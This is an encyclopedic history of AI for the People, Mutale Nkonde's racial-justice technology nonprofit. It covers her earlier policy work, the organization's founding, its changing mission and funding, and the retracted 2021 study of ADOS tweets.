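# AI for the People: its founding by Mutale Nkonde and its history

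## Mutale Nkonde's work before and around the founding

AI for the People (AFP) is a small nonprofit in Brooklyn, New York, that works to bring racial justice into decisions about technology. Mutale Nkonde, a policy analyst and former broadcast journalist, is its founder and chief executive. According to Salzburg Global's speaker profile, *Mutale Nkonde*, AFP now advises decision-makers who want to develop AI responsibly. Most accounts of AFP's origins are short biographies like this one, which Nkonde or AFP supplied to the institutions that publish them. They differ on dates and credit, so congressional documents and reporting from the time deserve more weight where they conflict.

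Nkonde began her career producing television documentaries for the BBC, CNN and ABC, according to *Mutale Nkonde*, an alumni page from Harvard's Berkman Klein Center for Internet & Society. She then moved into politics, working on Barack Obama's 2008 presidential campaign. After that, she was director of labor at the consulting firm Bill Lynch Associates and then ran her own consultancy, Nkonde & Associates.

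Nkonde's move into technology began in 2013, when she became a community coding advocate working "opposite" Google's external relations team, according to London Speaker Bureau's *Mutale Nkonde*. The biography that the U.S. Congress (2022) posted when she testified at a House hearing describes a closer tie to the company, stating that she worked with Google's external affairs team in New York as a liaison for the nonprofit Black Girls CODE and left Google in 2018. Through that work she met Yvette Clarke, the Democrat who represents her part of Brooklyn in the House of Representatives.

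Nkonde began researching algorithmic bias after the data scientist Cathy O'Neil published *Weapons of Math Destruction* in 2016. Algorithmic bias means systematic differences in how an automated system treats groups of people, such as higher error rates for Black faces. O'Neil argued that developers choose what goes into a model and how much weight each factor gets, so their opinions shape a system that looks objective. Nkonde took up this argument in her later writing. She was a 2018–19 fellow at Data & Society, a research institute in New York, which she joined in 2018. Re-Imagine Europe's *Mutale Nkonde* dates her arrival to 2016, but the institute's own pages give the later dates.

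### The racial literacy report

The main written product of the fellowship was *Advancing Racial Literacy in Tech*, which Data & Society (2019) announced on 22 May 2019. Nkonde wrote it with Jessie Daniels, a sociologist at the City University of New York, and Darakhshan Mir, a computer scientist at Bucknell University. The paper bases its argument on a study by the Harvard professor Latanya Sweeney, who analyzed thousands of online ads that appeared after searches for first names. For names given more often to Black babies, the ads suggested an arrest record 81–86% of the time on Reuters and 92–95% on Google. White-associated names did not produce the same pattern. Daniels and colleagues point out that the ad systems worked as designed, and that their designers had not considered race.

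Technology companies were by then talking a lot about ethics. Daniels and colleagues welcome this but find it incomplete, because the conversation about race had narrowed to recruitment, "diversity and inclusion" programs and tests for implicit bias.

Recruitment had brought in few Black and Latino employees. At Facebook, which the three researchers considered typical, 2% of employees were Black and 4% Latino, and these employees often had to educate their coworkers and managers about race on top of their jobs. People in the industry told the researchers that diversity programs often used words like "background" and "experience" to avoid talking about race. Nkonde was blunter, telling the news site VentureBeat in remarks excerpted by the Berkman Klein Center (2019) that people "don't want to acknowledge race" and that pretending it doesn't matter reinforces racist patterns.

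Daniels and colleagues object to implicit-bias training for a different reason. The training relies on a computer test that measures how strongly a person associates a group, such as Black people, with evaluations like "good" or "bad". They accept that such tests show most people are more biased than they would like. But they write that two decades of diagnosing bias had not produced results, and that the idea that brains are "hard-wired" for prejudice leaves people with nothing to do about it.

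What they propose instead is racial literacy, a skill that people who build technology can learn. It has three parts:

- **Intellectual understanding** of how structural racism works in algorithms and platforms. This includes treating racism as a current problem, seeing how race intersects with class, gender and sexuality, and having a vocabulary for discussing it.
- **Emotional intelligence** for resolving racially stressful situations at work. Daniels and colleagues describe five stages, from denial ("I don't see a problem here") to a commitment to stopping the harm.
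- **Commitment to action**, which can start with staff or with management, and which has to end in actual plans.

The planned next steps included online videos, an assessment tool, a curriculum for computer science classes, pilot workshops and a meeting in late 2019.

The evidence for this remedy is thin. Daniels and colleagues write that racial literacy has already proven effective in medicine, but the works they cite there concern schools, doctoral students and a nursing program. They describe no trial at a technology company and do not say how many people they interviewed. According to CS4All's *Racial Literacy in Tech*, New York City's computer science program for public schools nevertheless uses all three parts of the definition, alongside training teachers to handle racially stressful moments in class.

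### From briefings to bills

During the same fellowship, according to Data & Society's *Mutale Nkonde*, she founded the Dorothy Vaughan Tech Symposium, a series of briefings on Capitol Hill. Vaughan was a Black mathematician at NASA. Nkonde's comments at the time suggest why she wanted to brief lawmakers. In a Data & Society fellows' talk, she stressed how little urgency Congress felt about racial bias in machine learning. MIT Technology Review, in *Congress wants to protect you from biased algorithms* (2019), quoted her as saying that only "three or four members" understood the proposals then in circulation.

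In *A Case for Critical Public Interest Technologists*, Nkonde (2019) describes joining a team that briefed Clarke's office on facial recognition, tools that inform bail decisions, and software that screens job candidates. The team explained how these technologies affect women, people of color, and LGBTQ and disabled people. Nkonde wrote that Clarke became the House sponsor of the Algorithmic Accountability Act "in part thanks to these conversations".

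Clarke and two Democratic senators, Ron Wyden and Cory Booker, introduced the bill on 10 April 2019. It would have worked through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and antitrust agency. The release from Sen. Ron Wyden's office, *Wyden, Booker, Clarke Introduce Bill Requiring Companies To Target Bias* (2019), and Wyden's statement in the Congressional Record (2019) set out the same sequence:

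1. The FTC would write rules requiring companies to carry out impact assessments of highly sensitive automated decision systems. An impact assessment is a documented study of the harm a system may do. The duty would apply to systems already in use as well as new ones.
2. Each company would examine its systems, including the data it had used to train them, for effects on accuracy, fairness, bias, discrimination, privacy and security.
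3. It would also evaluate how well its information systems protected consumers' personal data.
4. It would correct any problems it found.

These duties would have applied only to companies under the FTC's authority that had more than $50 million in annual revenue, held data on more than a million consumers or devices, or were data brokers.

In a later interview with the business magazine Worth, Nkonde likened the approach to the way the Food and Drug Administration evaluates the safety of products. The comparison is loose, since the bill would have had companies assess their own systems. The bill stalled in that Congress. ProPublica's *H.R.2231* (2019) lists 31 cosponsors, all Democrats, and no major action after the bill went to a subcommittee the day after its introduction. Nkonde had told the business news outlet The Plug, in TPInsights' *Black Lawmakers are in the Fight to Regulate Tech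 (Part II)*, that the bill was not a plan to fix racism in technology, but "it puts race in the conversation". In September 2025, Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2025) announced a new version.

Clarke introduced two more bills that summer. The DEEP FAKES Accountability Act of 12 June 2019 would have required creators of faked video to add an irremovable watermark and let victims sue, as the Washington Examiner reported in *Bill won't stop meddling in 2020 elections, say technology experts* (2019). It died in committee, according to LegiScan's *DEEP FAKES Accountability Act* (2019). The No Biometric Barriers to Housing Act of 25 July would have banned facial recognition and other biometric systems in certain federally assisted rental housing and given the housing department a year to report on where such systems were already in use, according to ProPublica's *H.R.4008* (2019).

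### The example of Atlantic Plaza Towers

The housing bill came out of a dispute in Clarke's district, which Nkonde wrote about in "Automated Anti-Blackness", an essay the Berkman Klein Center dates to 31 May 2020. Nelson Management Group, the landlord of Atlantic Plaza Towers, wanted to install facial recognition at the entrance. The two apartment buildings in Brownsville, Brooklyn, have 718 rent-regulated units, and about 90% of the residents are people of color. Nkonde went to a tenants' forum there one November night and found at least 75 Black residents discussing the privacy implications of biometrics. This struck her because most of the campaigning against facial recognition she had seen was on behalf of Black people but seldom led by them. She also learned that management was already using camera images to fine tenants for infractions such as failing to separate their recycling.

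The proposed system would photograph a face at the door and look for a match among approved residents. Nkonde worried about incorrect matches. With so little regulation of biometric data, a building manager could connect the cameras to a mugshot database. If the software then mistook a tenant for someone with a criminal record, the tenant might be refused entry or, if the building worked with the police, detained.

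Nkonde used two tests from 2018 to show that the errors would affect some groups more than others. The computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru had found that commercial systems were 99% accurate at identifying the gender of lighter-skinned men, but wrong in 35% of photos of darker-skinned women. The American Civil Liberties Union used Amazon's Rekognition software to compare pictures of members of Congress with mugshots. The software matched 28 members to other people, and nearly 40% of those false matches were people of color, who made up about 20% of Congress. The second test is much closer to the Brownsville case, because it involved deciding whether two pictures show the same person. The first tested gender identification, so the 35% figure is not an estimate of the share of Black women whom a door camera would lock out.

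The complaint went beyond accuracy. Nkonde thought the word "bias" was too weak for technology that repeats an older pattern, and she compared the cameras to a 1713 New York law that made enslaved people over 14 carry lanterns at night so that white people could see them. On that view, a perfectly accurate camera would still be surveillance of a Black community. In keeping with this, she recommended a five-year moratorium on facial recognition in public housing and impact assessments by government vendors. If a facial recognition system proved discriminatory, she wanted it banned across the city housing authority's properties, whereas the Algorithmic Accountability Act would have required the company only to correct the problem.

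The tenants won when Nelson withdrew its application to the state agency. Nkonde credited press coverage built around the residents' own stories. Moran (2020), a tenant leader, adds in *Atlantic Plaza Towers Tenants Won a Halt to Facial Recognition* that it helped to have data scientists explain the technology's errors. Rep. Yvette Clarke's office (2019) called the protest a catalyst for the federal housing bill. The bill may not have protected these tenants, however, because it covered public and federally assisted housing, and Atlantic Plaza Towers was a private development where some tenants received federal rent assistance.

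### How large was Nkonde's role?

Accounts of Nkonde's part in the Algorithmic Accountability Act vary a good deal, and those from 2019 give her a modest role. Five days after the bill's introduction, MIT Technology Review described her as a researcher "who was involved in the process" and cited her as saying that the bill came from many months of discussion among legislators, researchers and other experts. In her own article that week, Nkonde wrote of joining a team. The author note in the racial literacy report describes her as "part of the team that helped introduce" the bill, and profiles at Harvard and Stanford use much the same phrase.

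Other biographies give Nkonde a larger role. London Speaker Bureau calls her the "legislative lead" on both this bill and the deepfakes bill. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies' *Mutale Nkonde* calls her the "lead advocate" for this bill's introduction, and OHCHR's *Mutale Nkonde*, a profile for a United Nations human rights meeting, calls her the "chief advocate", starting in 2017. The sources also disagree about when her work began. According to Daniels and colleagues, she had been advising Clarke since 2016. The biography that the U.S. Congress posted says the two had worked together since 2015, but that Nkonde approached Clarke about biased algorithms and helped draft the bill in or after 2018.

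The congressional documents do not settle what Nkonde's role was. Sen. Ron Wyden's statement in the Congressional Record credits Booker and Clarke and no outside adviser, but this proves little, since lawmakers rarely name the people who helped with a draft. The release from Wyden's office is slightly better evidence because it lists outside supporters: Data for Black Lives, Georgetown Law's Center on Privacy & Technology and the National Hispanic Media Coalition. Nkonde is not among them. The evidence fits an account in which she briefed Clarke's office with others, helped persuade Clarke to sponsor the bill and probably contributed to the House version. Only the biographies support the word "lead", in either sense.

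The Oxford Internet Institute's *Mutale Nkonde* credits AFP itself, which "launched by leading the advocacy" for the bill. But the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies dates AFP's start to March 2020, eleven months after Clarke introduced the bill. More likely, Nkonde's earlier work later became part of the organization's story.

### The Harvard and Stanford fellowships

Nkonde left Data & Society in 2019 for two fellowships at once. At the Berkman Klein Center in the 2019–20 academic year, she planned an ethnographic study of how congressional staff learn about AI policy, which followed naturally from the Capitol Hill briefings. Re-Imagine Europe describes the study as under way. The Berkman Klein Center's page lists more than thirty of her articles, interviews and other media items from 2019 to 2021, but no publication from the study.

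Nkonde's other post was at Stanford's Digital Civil Society Lab. Stanford PACS's *Mutale Nkonde* lists her as a non-resident fellow there in 2019–20 and 2020–21. Her research at the lab included racialized election disinformation.

AFP's founding overlapped with Nkonde's academic fellowships, though some biographies wrongly place it after them. According to Stanford PACS, AFP was still an organization that Nkonde "envisioned" at the beginning of 2020, and she expected it to be a policy shop. By late May, the University of Notre Dame podcast With a Side of Knowledge was introducing her as AFP's founding CEO and a current fellow at both Harvard and Stanford. Of her three fellowships, only the one at Data & Society had clearly ended before AFP began.

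## How AI for the People was founded, defined and funded

### The founding date

Published accounts differ on whether AFP started in 2019 or 2020. The MacArthur Foundation's page on its grants to AFP, *AI for the People*, describes it as "launched" and "founded" in 2019. The Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies and Trellis's *Mutale Nkonde* both give March 2020, but they share much of their wording and evidently come from the same supplied biography, so they count as one source for the date.

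Both years can be right, because different events can count as an organization's founding. A founder can begin work under a name at any time. The organization becomes a legal entity when a state accepts its incorporation papers. It is recognized as a charity later, when the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, approves its application for 501(c)(3) status, which makes gifts to it tax-deductible.

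"We incorporated in October, 2019," Nkonde told Roddy Schrock's *Informer* podcast, in an episode that seems to date from 2021. The March date matches the IRS ruling on AFP's charitable status. 501c3 Lookup's *AI FOR THE PEOPLE INC*, which republishes IRS data, dates that ruling to March 2020. It classes AFP as an independent corporation and a public charity, meaning one that draws a substantial part of its support from government or the general public.

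AFP applied on Form 1023-EZ, which the IRS's *Instructions for Form 1023-EZ* (2025) call a streamlined application. Applicants attest to when and where they incorporated, as a letter from the IRS (2023) to a different organization shows, so AFP must have been incorporated before the March ruling.

AFP was most likely incorporated in October 2019, spent the winter planning and received recognition in March 2020, which the later biographies treat as its beginning. This sequence explains why Stanford could describe AFP as something Nkonde still "envisioned" early in 2020, when she had a legal entity but hardly a program. The October date is the least certain part, since it rests on Nkonde's memory and a machine-made transcript. MacArthur's date of 2019 supports the year, though the foundation probably took it from AFP. AFP's Form 1023-EZ and the corporate register of the state where it incorporated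 would both give the exact date of incorporation.

An October incorporation also makes it less likely that AFP itself led the advocacy for the Algorithmic Accountability Act, as the Oxford Internet Institute claims, because Clarke had introduced the Act about six months earlier. Hope Global Forums' *Mutale Nkonde* makes the same claim, but Data & Society, Salzburg Global and Trellis all credit Nkonde personally. An informal project could have used the AFP name before October, but neither biography that credits AFP mentions one.

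### From lobbying to popular culture

Nkonde said on the *Informer* podcast that she and her colleagues incorporated AFP expecting to spend 2020 lobbying through meetings and briefings, which she was already good at. They turned to popular culture later. Her account differs from the usual explanation, which is that she was tired of waiting for Congress. London Speaker Bureau says she found Clarke's bills difficult to move and "decided to look for new ways to influence AI policy".

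The plan changed because the pandemic stopped people from traveling to meetings and because members of the policy community who had welcomed Nkonde as an individual "became very hostile", she said, to the idea of an organization with institutional funding. She did not name them, and hers is the only account of the hostility. AFP had already raised money, so she considered doing no work for a year or closing down. She then concluded that briefings serve to communicate and educate, which she, as a former television producer, could do by other means.

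The stalled bills gave Nkonde a reason to doubt briefings. She told Schrock that her side had lacked language that busy lawmakers could absorb quickly. She also blamed the politics of the time, naming Paul Ryan in the House, Mitch McConnell in the Senate and Donald Trump in the White House. That is partly wrong, because Ryan had left Congress in January 2019 and Democrats controlled the House when Clarke introduced all three bills. A Republican Senate might have blocked the bills later, but they stalled in House committees that Clarke's own party ran.

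The new theory was that art would come first and policy would follow. Nkonde wanted AFP to create moments of strong public feeling about racial bias in technology, which would give lawyers, policymakers and politicians "permission to go forward". She pointed out that lawmakers receive many white papers and briefings but little art. Her models included the songs of the civil rights movement and the street art in Minneapolis after the uprising there.

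Nkonde also had a grievance about jobs. *Mutale Nkonde on how the funding community can realize anti-racist futures*, her essay for the Ford Foundation, describes three fellowships in three years for which she earned under $25,000, without healthcare or a clear route to permanent work. White colleagues doing similar work, she wrote, drew market salaries with full benefits. She had also put out a call on Twitter for Black technologists working in US nonprofits and received fewer than ten replies in four days, though this is weak evidence about the labor market. The essay shows that she thought of AFP partly as an answer to how the field treated Black professionals. Its author note gives AFP's aim as ending their under-representation in the American technology sector.

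### How AFP has described itself

The earliest descriptions of AFP focus on teaching the public. In 2020 Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity described AFP as a nonprofit that wanted to use popular culture to teach Black audiences what AI in public life meant for social justice. Nkonde's project at the center was to do this through hip-hop, focusing on how AI systems shape people's access to political information. The MacArthur Foundation wrote the same year that AFP would learn from technology experts how AI systems affected Black lives, then make content with journalists, television producers, filmmakers and visual artists.

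AFP was next described as a "creative agency", a label that covered more than one purpose. 501c3 Lookup lists its mission as using journalism, television, music and film to build a shared understanding of how to reach an "anti racist technical future". Fast Company's event biography of Nkonde lists the same four media, but gives the mission as training people from under-represented groups to use them, so that researchers, policymakers and advocates would apply a "racially literate lens" to technology. The people AFP wanted to train were now separate from the audience it wanted to persuade. The phrase "racially literate lens" recalls the report Nkonde had co-written at Data & Society.

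By 2021 AFP was calling itself a communications firm or agency. The Nathan Cummings Foundation, which named Nkonde a finalist that year, described two lines of work:

- **"Race, Technology, and the Black Body"** dealt with the civil rights effects of government surveillance, such as police facial recognition, fingerprinting by immigration authorities and the FBI's use of location data.
- **"Race, Technology and Information Technology"** used social media analysis to find disinformation and reduce engagement with it.

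Descriptions of AFP's mission varied. AFP's own Idealist listing, *AI for the People Inc*, says the mission is to add "a technical analysis to racial justice", while the Council on Foundations' profile says it is to add "a justice analysis to all discussions about tech". The first wording suits civil rights groups that have not thought much about software, and the second technologists who have not thought much about race. Nkonde told Schrock that AFP reviewed its work and partners every six months and would probably need four or five years "to say exactly what we do".

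In 2023, MacArthur described AFP as supporting a wider audience of journalists, artists, policymakers and technologists, and as concerned with harm to Black people "around the globe". Popular culture was still its main tool, but the aim was to get African Americans to take part in decisions about technology as well as understand it. A conference biography from about the same time explicitly links popular culture to legislation, describing it as a way to increase support for policies against algorithmic bias.

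The newer biographies no longer mention popular culture. Hope Global Forums, Trellis and the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies all call AFP a "public sector Responsible AI Team" that focuses on product policy, the rules for what a technology company's products may do. The phrase is odd because a responsible AI team is normally a group inside a technology company that reviews its products for harm, while AFP is a private nonprofit that belongs to neither a company nor the public sector. Presumably it means that AFP does similar work in the public interest.

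Descriptions written in 2020 show that Nkonde did not start AI for the People as a product policy team, although the Center for Critical Race and Digital Studies and Trellis also use that label for the organization as it was in March 2020.

The most recent descriptions present AFP as an adviser. OHCHR's profile, from about 2025, calls it a nonprofit that advocates responsible approaches to AI development. Salzburg Global's, updated in February 2026, calls it a global nonprofit that advises "major decision makers". Worth lists a United Nations technology project and investors in venture capital funds among AFP's clients. Nkonde had earlier told Schrock that technology companies were already asking AFP how to design their systems differently, so advising was not entirely new.

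Through all these versions, AFP has maintained that people build racial inequality into technology in how they design and govern it. Its intended audience has moved from Black communities toward governments, companies and investors, and its method from entertainment toward advice. This partly returned AFP to its first plan, since Nkonde had set it up to brief people in power. Race has become less prominent in the one-line summaries of AFP. Neither OHCHR's nor Salzburg Global's mentions it, although both profiles go on to describe work about Black people.

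### Grants

AFP's funders must report their grants in tax filings, and Grantable's *Ai for the People Inc* compiles these grants. It lists 19 grants from nine funders between 2020 and 2024, totaling $2.43 million.

| Funder | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MacArthur Foundation | $20,000 | $200,000 | – | $175,000 | $175,000 | $570,000 |
| Craig Newmark Foundation | – | – | $250,000 | $200,000 | – | $450,000 |
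| Surdna Foundation | – | – | – | $150,000 | $250,000 | $400,000 |
| Ford Foundation | – | $150,000 | $150,000 | – | – | $300,000 |
| Mitchell Kapor Foundation | – | – | – | $150,000 | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Rockefeller Philanthropy Advisors | – | – | $65,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $265,000 |
| Lenfest Institute for Journalism | $50,000 | $75,000 | – | – | – | $125,000 |
| MoveOn.org Civic Action | $15,000 | – | – | – | – | $15,000 |
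| Guild of Future Architects Foundation | $5,000 | – | – | – | – | $5,000 |
| **All funders** | **$90,000** | **$425,000** | **$465,000** | **$775,000** | **$675,000** | **$2,430,000** |

The two largest early funders' own records match the compilation. MacArthur reports $20,000 in 2020 for a five-month survey of organizations working on race, technology and social justice, followed by two-year grants of $200,000 in 2021 and $350,000 in 2023. The Ford Foundation reports one $300,000 grant, approved in May 2021 and running from April 2021 to March 2023. The figure for the other $1.56 million comes from Grantable's reading of the filings.

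The yearly totals show AFP's growth only roughly because they count grants in two ways. Grantable splits Ford's grant and MacArthur's second two-year grant into annual installments but counts all of MacArthur's first two-year grant in 2021. Spreading that $200,000 evenly would lower the 2021 total to $325,000 and raise the 2022 total to $565,000, making the 2023 increase smaller. The total fell in 2024 because there was no Newmark grant, and a larger Surdna grant only partly offset the loss. Grantable warns that filings appear late, so the 2024 figure may be incomplete.

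Most of the money, about $1.88 million or 77% of the total, was general support, which covers an organization's running costs rather than a single project. The main exception was the Kapor foundation's $300,000 for an "Actionable AI" project. Ford also gave general support, though it described the purpose as strengthening AFP's leadership in disinformation research and in countering disinformation aimed at communities of color. In her Ford essay, Nkonde had urged philanthropists to give more unrestricted funding of this kind to nonprofits led by people of color and to relax reporting requirements permanently.

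### Revenue, spending and governance

AFP's income in 2022 was much larger than these grants. 501c3 Lookup gives revenue of $934,125 for the year ending in December 2022, about twice the $465,000 that Grantable lists. (Elsewhere the same page gives AFP a financial year ending in November, but the IRS codes it reproduces point to December.)

Timing could explain part of the $469,125 gap. Nonprofits that use accrual accounting record a multi-year grant as revenue when the funder commits to it, so AFP may have counted money in 2022 that arrived in 2023. This cannot explain the whole gap, because money that funders still owed at the end of the year would count as an asset, and AFP's total assets were only $289,411. The same accounting would also move Ford's 2022 installment back into 2021, which would widen the gap. Some payments listed under 2023 could also have reached AFP in 2022 if the funders'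 financial years differ from AFP's.

The rest may have come from sources that Grantable does not cover. Money from individual donors, government agencies, and consulting or speaking fees would not appear in foundations' filings. AFP's Form 990, the yearly return in which a US nonprofit reports its income, spending and officers, would narrow down the possibilities because it separates gifts and grants from earned income.

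Given its revenue, AFP must have spent at least $645,000 in 2022 to finish the year with assets of $289,411, unless it began the year in debt. Those assets equaled less than four months of revenue, so AFP depended on new funding.

It is harder to tell how much of the spending went to staff. A full Form 990 would give the number of employees and name the board members, but 501c3 Lookup names only Nkonde, as the contact for IRS mail. Charity Navigator's *Ai for the People Inc* credits AFP with a policy on keeping records and with no significant diversion of assets, but gives it no credit for financial statements or for posting its tax return on its website.

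## The 2020 election disinformation study and its retraction

Nkonde's hip-hop project at Stanford's Center for Comparative Studies in Race and Ethnicity was titled "Black Disinformation Resistors". During the 2020 presidential election, AFP also took on disinformation aimed at Black voters through an online campaign in Philadelphia, in which it took part, and a study of Twitter led by Nkonde. A Harvard journal published the study in January 2021 and retracted it that December.

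People had good reason to worry about disinformation, which is false or misleading information spread on purpose. In written testimony for an October 2020 House hearing, Overton (2020) described how Donald Trump's 2016 campaign had put 3.5 million African Americans in a category labeled "Deterrence" and used targeted ads to discourage people in it from voting. Black people were 15% of Michigan's population but 33% of the Michigan voters in that category. In the last days of the 2020 race, activists and researchers again saw messages discouraging Black and Latino voters, according to WHYY's *Black and Latino voters flooded with disinformation in election's final days*. The dispute over the Harvard study was about whether one Black-led movement contributed to this problem.

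### AFP's part in the campaign and the study

The Philadelphia campaign used the hashtag #VoteDownCOVID. Its organizers recruited local media makers and activists with large social media followings, then helped them create and spread messages against voter suppression, online and offline. *Disinformation creep* (Nkonde, Rodriguez, Cortana and colleagues, 2021), the study that Harvard later retracted, describes the campaign this way. The Council on Foundations adds that the team's analysis of tweets informed the campaign.

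According to the study's funding note, Nkonde, Shakira King and Joan Mukogosi drew their salaries from a general operating grant from the Lenfest Institute's Philadelphia COVID-19 Community Information Fund, which may explain why a Brooklyn nonprofit was working in Philadelphia. MoveOn, a progressive advocacy group and political action committee, gave them a grant for the campaign but not for the research. The three were evidently AFP's team, since Lenfest and MoveOn both reported grants to AFP that year and the University at Buffalo's entry for *Disinformation creep* lists AFP among the authors' affiliations.

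Three of the paper's ten authors, including the lead author, came from AFP. MoveOn paid the salaries of five others and arranged access to Twitter data that the team could not have collected alone. The remaining two, Maria Rodriguez and Leonard Cortana, worked at universities. Nkonde and colleagues disclosed that MoveOn had supported the Democratic presidential campaign and run get-out-the-vote messaging for Black voters. MoveOn therefore had a stake in a study of people who were telling Black voters to withhold support from the Democratic nominee.

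### ADOS and its critics

The study was about American Descendants of Slavery (ADOS), a movement founded in 2016 by Yvette Carnell, a former Democratic staffer, and Antonio Moore, a lawyer. The movement seeks reparations for Black Americans descended from people enslaved in the United States. The ADOS Advocacy Foundation, which Carnell set up in 2021, calls itself a grassroots organization and traces today's racial gaps to slavery. In a 2023 presentation in Fulton County, Georgia, the foundation asked for federal cash payments starting at $20 trillion and for further measures that would continue at least until the wealth gap with white Americans closes.

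Morgan State University's Institute for Urban Research traces the platform to two arguments. Carnell stressed descent from people enslaved in the United States as the basis of a distinct Black American identity. Moore wrote about the wealth gap, including in a 2018 report with the economist Sandy Darity.

The emphasis on lineage also draws the most criticism, because it separates Black Americans from Black immigrants. A column in UT News, *Descendants of Slavery Movement Undermines the Spirit of Black History Month* (2020), describes an increasingly bitter debate over whether slavery or African ancestry should define Black identity. Aiwuyor, writing for the Institute of the Black World, accuses ADOS leaders of trying to limit visas for Black immigrants and refusing to work with older reparations groups. Aiwuyor also accuses leaders and members of "swarming" Black scholars and activists, a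 form of harassment online and in person.

In August 2020, Carnell told CNN that ADOS encouraged people to vote for Democrats running for lower offices, but that the presidential nominee would get "no love" without a reparations plan and a budget for it. "We haven't encouraged anyone to stay home," she said. Nkonde and colleagues quoted this in their article, but it fits poorly with some of their conclusions.

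### What the study claimed

The *HKS Misinformation Review*, a journal of Harvard Kennedy School's Shorenstein Center, published the article on 18 January 2021. Nkonde and colleagues used two sets of tweets from November 2019 to September 2020. They scraped 534,000 tweets containing "ADOS" or one of two related terms. They also had access to 1.36 million tweets from the "firehose", Twitter's full stream of public tweets, which gave them accurate daily counts.

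They gave the name "disinformation creep" to a method of combining legitimate grievances with slight distortions and reinterpretations of breaking news. The result, they argued, is a worldview at odds with the interests of the people it claims to support. They presented four findings:

1. ADOS pushed its followers to the right on immigration. The example was a tweet from March 2020 about the pandemic, in which Carnell wrote that "borders matter". Nkonde and colleagues read this as a play on "Black Lives Matter".
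2. ADOS also used popular culture. Days after the actor Chadwick Boseman died on 28 August 2020, Moore promoted a critique of his film *Black Panther*. Boseman's death "barely registered" in the ADOS conversation, they wrote.
3. ADOS concentrated on the presidential race, urging supporters to vote "down-ballot", which means leaving the presidential contest blank and voting in the others.
4. ADOS tried to suppress the Black vote for the Democratic Party. Kamala Harris was the politician its accounts mentioned most, and Carnell had objected that neither Harris nor Barack Obama was a descendant of American slavery.

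They also concluded that ADOS had said little about COVID-19, and that this "lack of concern" undermined its claim to work for Black Americans.

Nkonde and colleagues called down-ballot voting a threat to Black turnout, but someone who casts a down-ballot vote has turned out. Their warning that blank presidential votes can matter in a close state was stronger. In Michigan in 2016, more than 75,000 ballots had no vote for president, and Trump won by about 10,000 votes. But openly withholding a vote until a candidate meets a demand is a bargaining tactic, and it becomes disinformation only if the people promoting it mislead voters. Nkonde and colleagues based their case that this had happened on their interpretation of a few tweets.

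### The complaint and the internal review

In June 2021 the ADOS Advocacy Foundation published a 13-page response and demanded an apology and a retraction, according to EURweb's *Black Movement ADOS Demands Apology from Harvard Kennedy School*. The foundation pointed to its founders' early coverage of the coronavirus. It also denied ever using breaking news to manipulate Black people into voting Republican or not voting, in a passage that an ADOS organizer later quoted in the Mississippi Free Press.

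The journal then commissioned an internal review from Alexei Abrahams, a data scientist at the Kennedy School who did not work directly for it. Abrahams (2021), in *Post-publication review*, recovered 91.5% of the scraped tweets and assessed each complaint, some of which he did not uphold. ADOS had objected to the focus on its two founders, but Abrahams found that their accounts were the two most retweeted in the data. ADOS also complained that the authors had linked it to Foundational Black Americans, a group that, according to ADOS, favors not voting. Abrahams gave the authors the benefit of the doubt because ADOS had added a disclaimer to its website only weeks before publication.

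Abrahams sided with ADOS on the main points. Both founders had tweeted condolences after Boseman's death. Nkonde and colleagues had Carnell's tweet in their data but did not mention it. In February 2020, Moore had posted a YouTube video urging viewers to take the virus seriously and warning them about a false claim that African Americans were genetically immune. Abrahams wrote that Nkonde and colleagues offered no evidence that "borders matter" alluded to Black Lives Matter or that it was one of many such tweets.

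Abrahams also proposed a more innocent explanation for the spikes in activity. The founders might tweet about ADOS all the time and get more attention when news draws in a wider Black audience. To rule this out, the authors would have had to show that the founders used the hashtag significantly more often around news events, which they had not tried to do.

### The external review and the sampling flaw

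The journal asked Bruce Desmarais, a political scientist at Penn State University, for a second opinion from outside Harvard. Desmarais (2021), in *Post-publication review*, dated 18 August, focused on how the team had collected its tweets. A search for "ADOS" can show whether people mention COVID-19 and ADOS in the same tweet, but it misses what they write about COVID-19 without using the word. It missed Moore's condolence tweet, for example, because the tweet did not mention ADOS. Nkonde and colleagues had assumed that if people did not discuss COVID-19 under a hashtag, they did not discuss it at all.

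Desmarais tested how much this mattered. He first downloaded the roughly 247,000 tweets from the original dataset that were still available to him. He then drew 500 accounts at random from that set, giving those with more ADOS tweets a higher chance of selection, and collected all their posts that were still available. From these posts he took a random sample with the same number of tweets per day as the first set. He counted how many tweets in each set contained common terms for COVID-19, or for Boseman on the day after his death.

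| Subject | Tweets from the original search | Wider tweets from 500 accounts |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, whole period | 3.2% | 4.6% |
| Boseman, 29 August 2020 | about 4% | about 5% |

These percentages are probably too low, because a tweet can discuss a subject without using an obvious keyword. For comparison, Desmarais cited a study in which about 11% of tweets by 20 US Senate candidates concerned COVID-19, but those candidates were campaigning in October 2020, during a new wave of infections. Desmarais did not consider the ADOS figure especially high, but he did not think it justified the phrase "lack of concern".

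The Boseman result is more damaging because the claim fails even on the original kind of sample. One tweet in 25 is a lot for a single person. Nkonde and colleagues had cited the low number of #ADOS tweets on the day Boseman died, but his account did not announce the death until 10 p.m. Eastern time, so much of the discussion came the next day. Abrahams added that a drop in hashtag use could mean ADOS supporters had stopped campaigning to mourn.

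The replication also has limits. Desmarais recovered only about half of the original tweets, far fewer than Abrahams had that same month, so the figures for the original search are approximate. He also left interpreting individual tweets to others because it was largely outside his expertise. But both reviewers noticed that the authors had described topic modeling, a statistical method for finding themes in large amounts of text, without reporting any results from it. That left a handful of tweets, which the authors said they had chosen because they "best illustrated the point we wanted to make".

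### What the authors conceded

The journal invited the authors to reply. In their joint response, Nkonde (2021) and the co-authors admitted that their failure to settle who speaks for ADOS was "a key logical and conceptual flaw". They had analyzed the founders' rhetoric, then argued that it was typical by citing the volume of tweets from everyone who used the hashtag. They confirmed that the topic modeling and network analysis came from an earlier, exploratory stage and did not produce the published findings. They also accepted that they had no evidence of anyone's intentions.

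They proposed rewriting the central finding as a much smaller claim, that the #ADOS content with the most engagement concerned grievances about identity more than policy, culture or advocacy. They acknowledged that some of the engagement might have come from critics. Supporting the claim would have required a comparison of engagement across different kinds of content, which they had not published.

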